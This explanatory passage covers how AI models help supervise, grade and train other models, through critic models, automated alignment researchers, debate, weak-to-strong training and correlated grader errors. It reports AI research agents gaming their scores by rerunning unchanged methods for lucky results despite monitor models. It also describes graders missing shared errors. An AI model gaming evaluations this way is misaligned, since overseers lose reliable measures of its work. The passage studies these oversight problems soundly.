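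The distillation step may offer no chance to correct such an error. The Motif team switched off its automatic checks at this point, so the student learned only from the teachers. For MiMo-V2.5, by contrast, Xiaomi's engineers added a reward for the outcome so that no single teacher would limit the student, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). That lets the student improve on its teachers, but only where someone has supplied a reliable way to score the outcome.

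### Models that help people judge

Developers can also use models to help human judges do better. OpenAI built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Contractors made the training data by inserting bugs into code and describing each one as if they had found it in a review. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reported that the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

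Models now review far more work, including research by other models. In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study in which AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours for each problem. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them.

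Before each test, the agents had to write a short paper about their method so that a person could follow it without rerunning the experiment. Two monitors, also models, checked that the code obeyed the rules and matched the paper. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use data from the tests. A later review of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, mostly agents rerunning an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

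For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and each researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, not counting the processors for the experiments.

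Chen and colleagues warn against treating the result as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. In its summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the human ideas closed 20 percent. These headline figures exaggerate the difference further, because the 20 percent is an average over six researchers. Anthropic adds that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

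Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, but they still depended on earlier human research. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on one published technique. People had also chosen the ten problems and checked the tests. The agents' methods didn't generalise well when the agents had only one test to work from.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 of these examples closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This suggests that a weaker model can help train a stronger one, at least when reliable tests exist. They didn't check whether the improvements would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

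### When nobody can check the work

A programmer can confirm that a bug is real once CriticGPT points it out, and the agents in Anthropic's study had scores to improve. The hard case is work that neither experts nor tests can evaluate. Suppose a model proposes a new way to set warfarin doses, based on an analysis that no pharmacist can follow. A pharmacist could still say whether the explanation sounds reasonable, but training on her approval would reward convincing explanations whether or not the doses were right. A clinical trial could show whether they were, but it might take years, which is far too slow for scoring each attempt in training.

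*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same concern about safety research. Much of it involves vague questions on which progress is hard to judge. Models could produce persuasive work with systematic errors that both people and other models overlook, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. This could happen even if no model was trying to deceive anyone.

One proposal is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides. This is meant to work because pointing out a flaw should be easier than hiding it. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges and found that debate helped when the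 judge couldn't read the text. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A pharmacist judging the new dosing method would be closer to that situation, because she could read the whole analysis and still not understand it.

Another proposal is weak-to-strong training, in which researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The method relies on the stronger model to generalise correctly even though some of the labels are wrong. To test this, researchers measure how close its performance comes to that of the same model trained on correct labels. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 and got performance close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

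In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods of this kind. The agents outperformed two human researchers who, according to Anthropic, spent seven days improving four existing methods.

All these experiments have the same limitation. The researchers had the correct answers and kept them from the judge or the weak model, so they could measure whether the method worked. Nobody has the answers yet for the new dosing method, so a developer would have to assume that a technique tested on easier problems still works on harder ones.

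### What models can't supply

Someone has to decide what counts as a good answer. Bai and colleagues said they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should develop them in future. In medicine, someone might have to decide how readily a model should send patients to a clinic. Sending more patients catches more bleeds but also fills appointments with people who are well. A model can estimate both effects, but a health service has to decide which balance to accept and answer for the result.

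Experts also know things that nobody has written down. Suppose staff at the pharmacist's clinic have learned that patients often misremember their warfarin dose, so they ask what colour the tablets are. If no guideline or article mentions this habit, a model is unlikely to suggest it, and a model that writes rubrics won't give credit for it. The pharmacist can add it to a demonstration or a rubric in a few minutes.

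Mistakes that several models share are harder to find. Suppose three graders each misjudge 10 percent of answers. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\ \text{percent}$$

of the time. If all three learned the same wrong fact and misjudge the same answers, the majority will still be wrong 10 percent of the time, and their perfect agreement will make the result look reliable.

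Comparing graders from different developers can reveal some of these errors. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a grader from the same family as the one used in training underestimated how much training had damaged medical answers. After training, it passed answers that another company's grader failed on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before training.

Graders can disagree sharply. When two of them compared science answers from the trained and untrained models, one preferred the untrained model's answers about 1 percent of the time and the other about 90 percent. Someone who knows the science would have to find out which grader was right.

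A developer can direct experts' time to where it is most useful. Suppose models from different companies grade 10,000 answers about medicines and disagree on 800. A pharmacist should look at many of those, but also check a random sample of the 9,200 on which the models agree. If she finds 6 mistakes in a sample of 200, the 9,200 probably contain around 280, and comparing the models' grades wouldn't reveal any of them.
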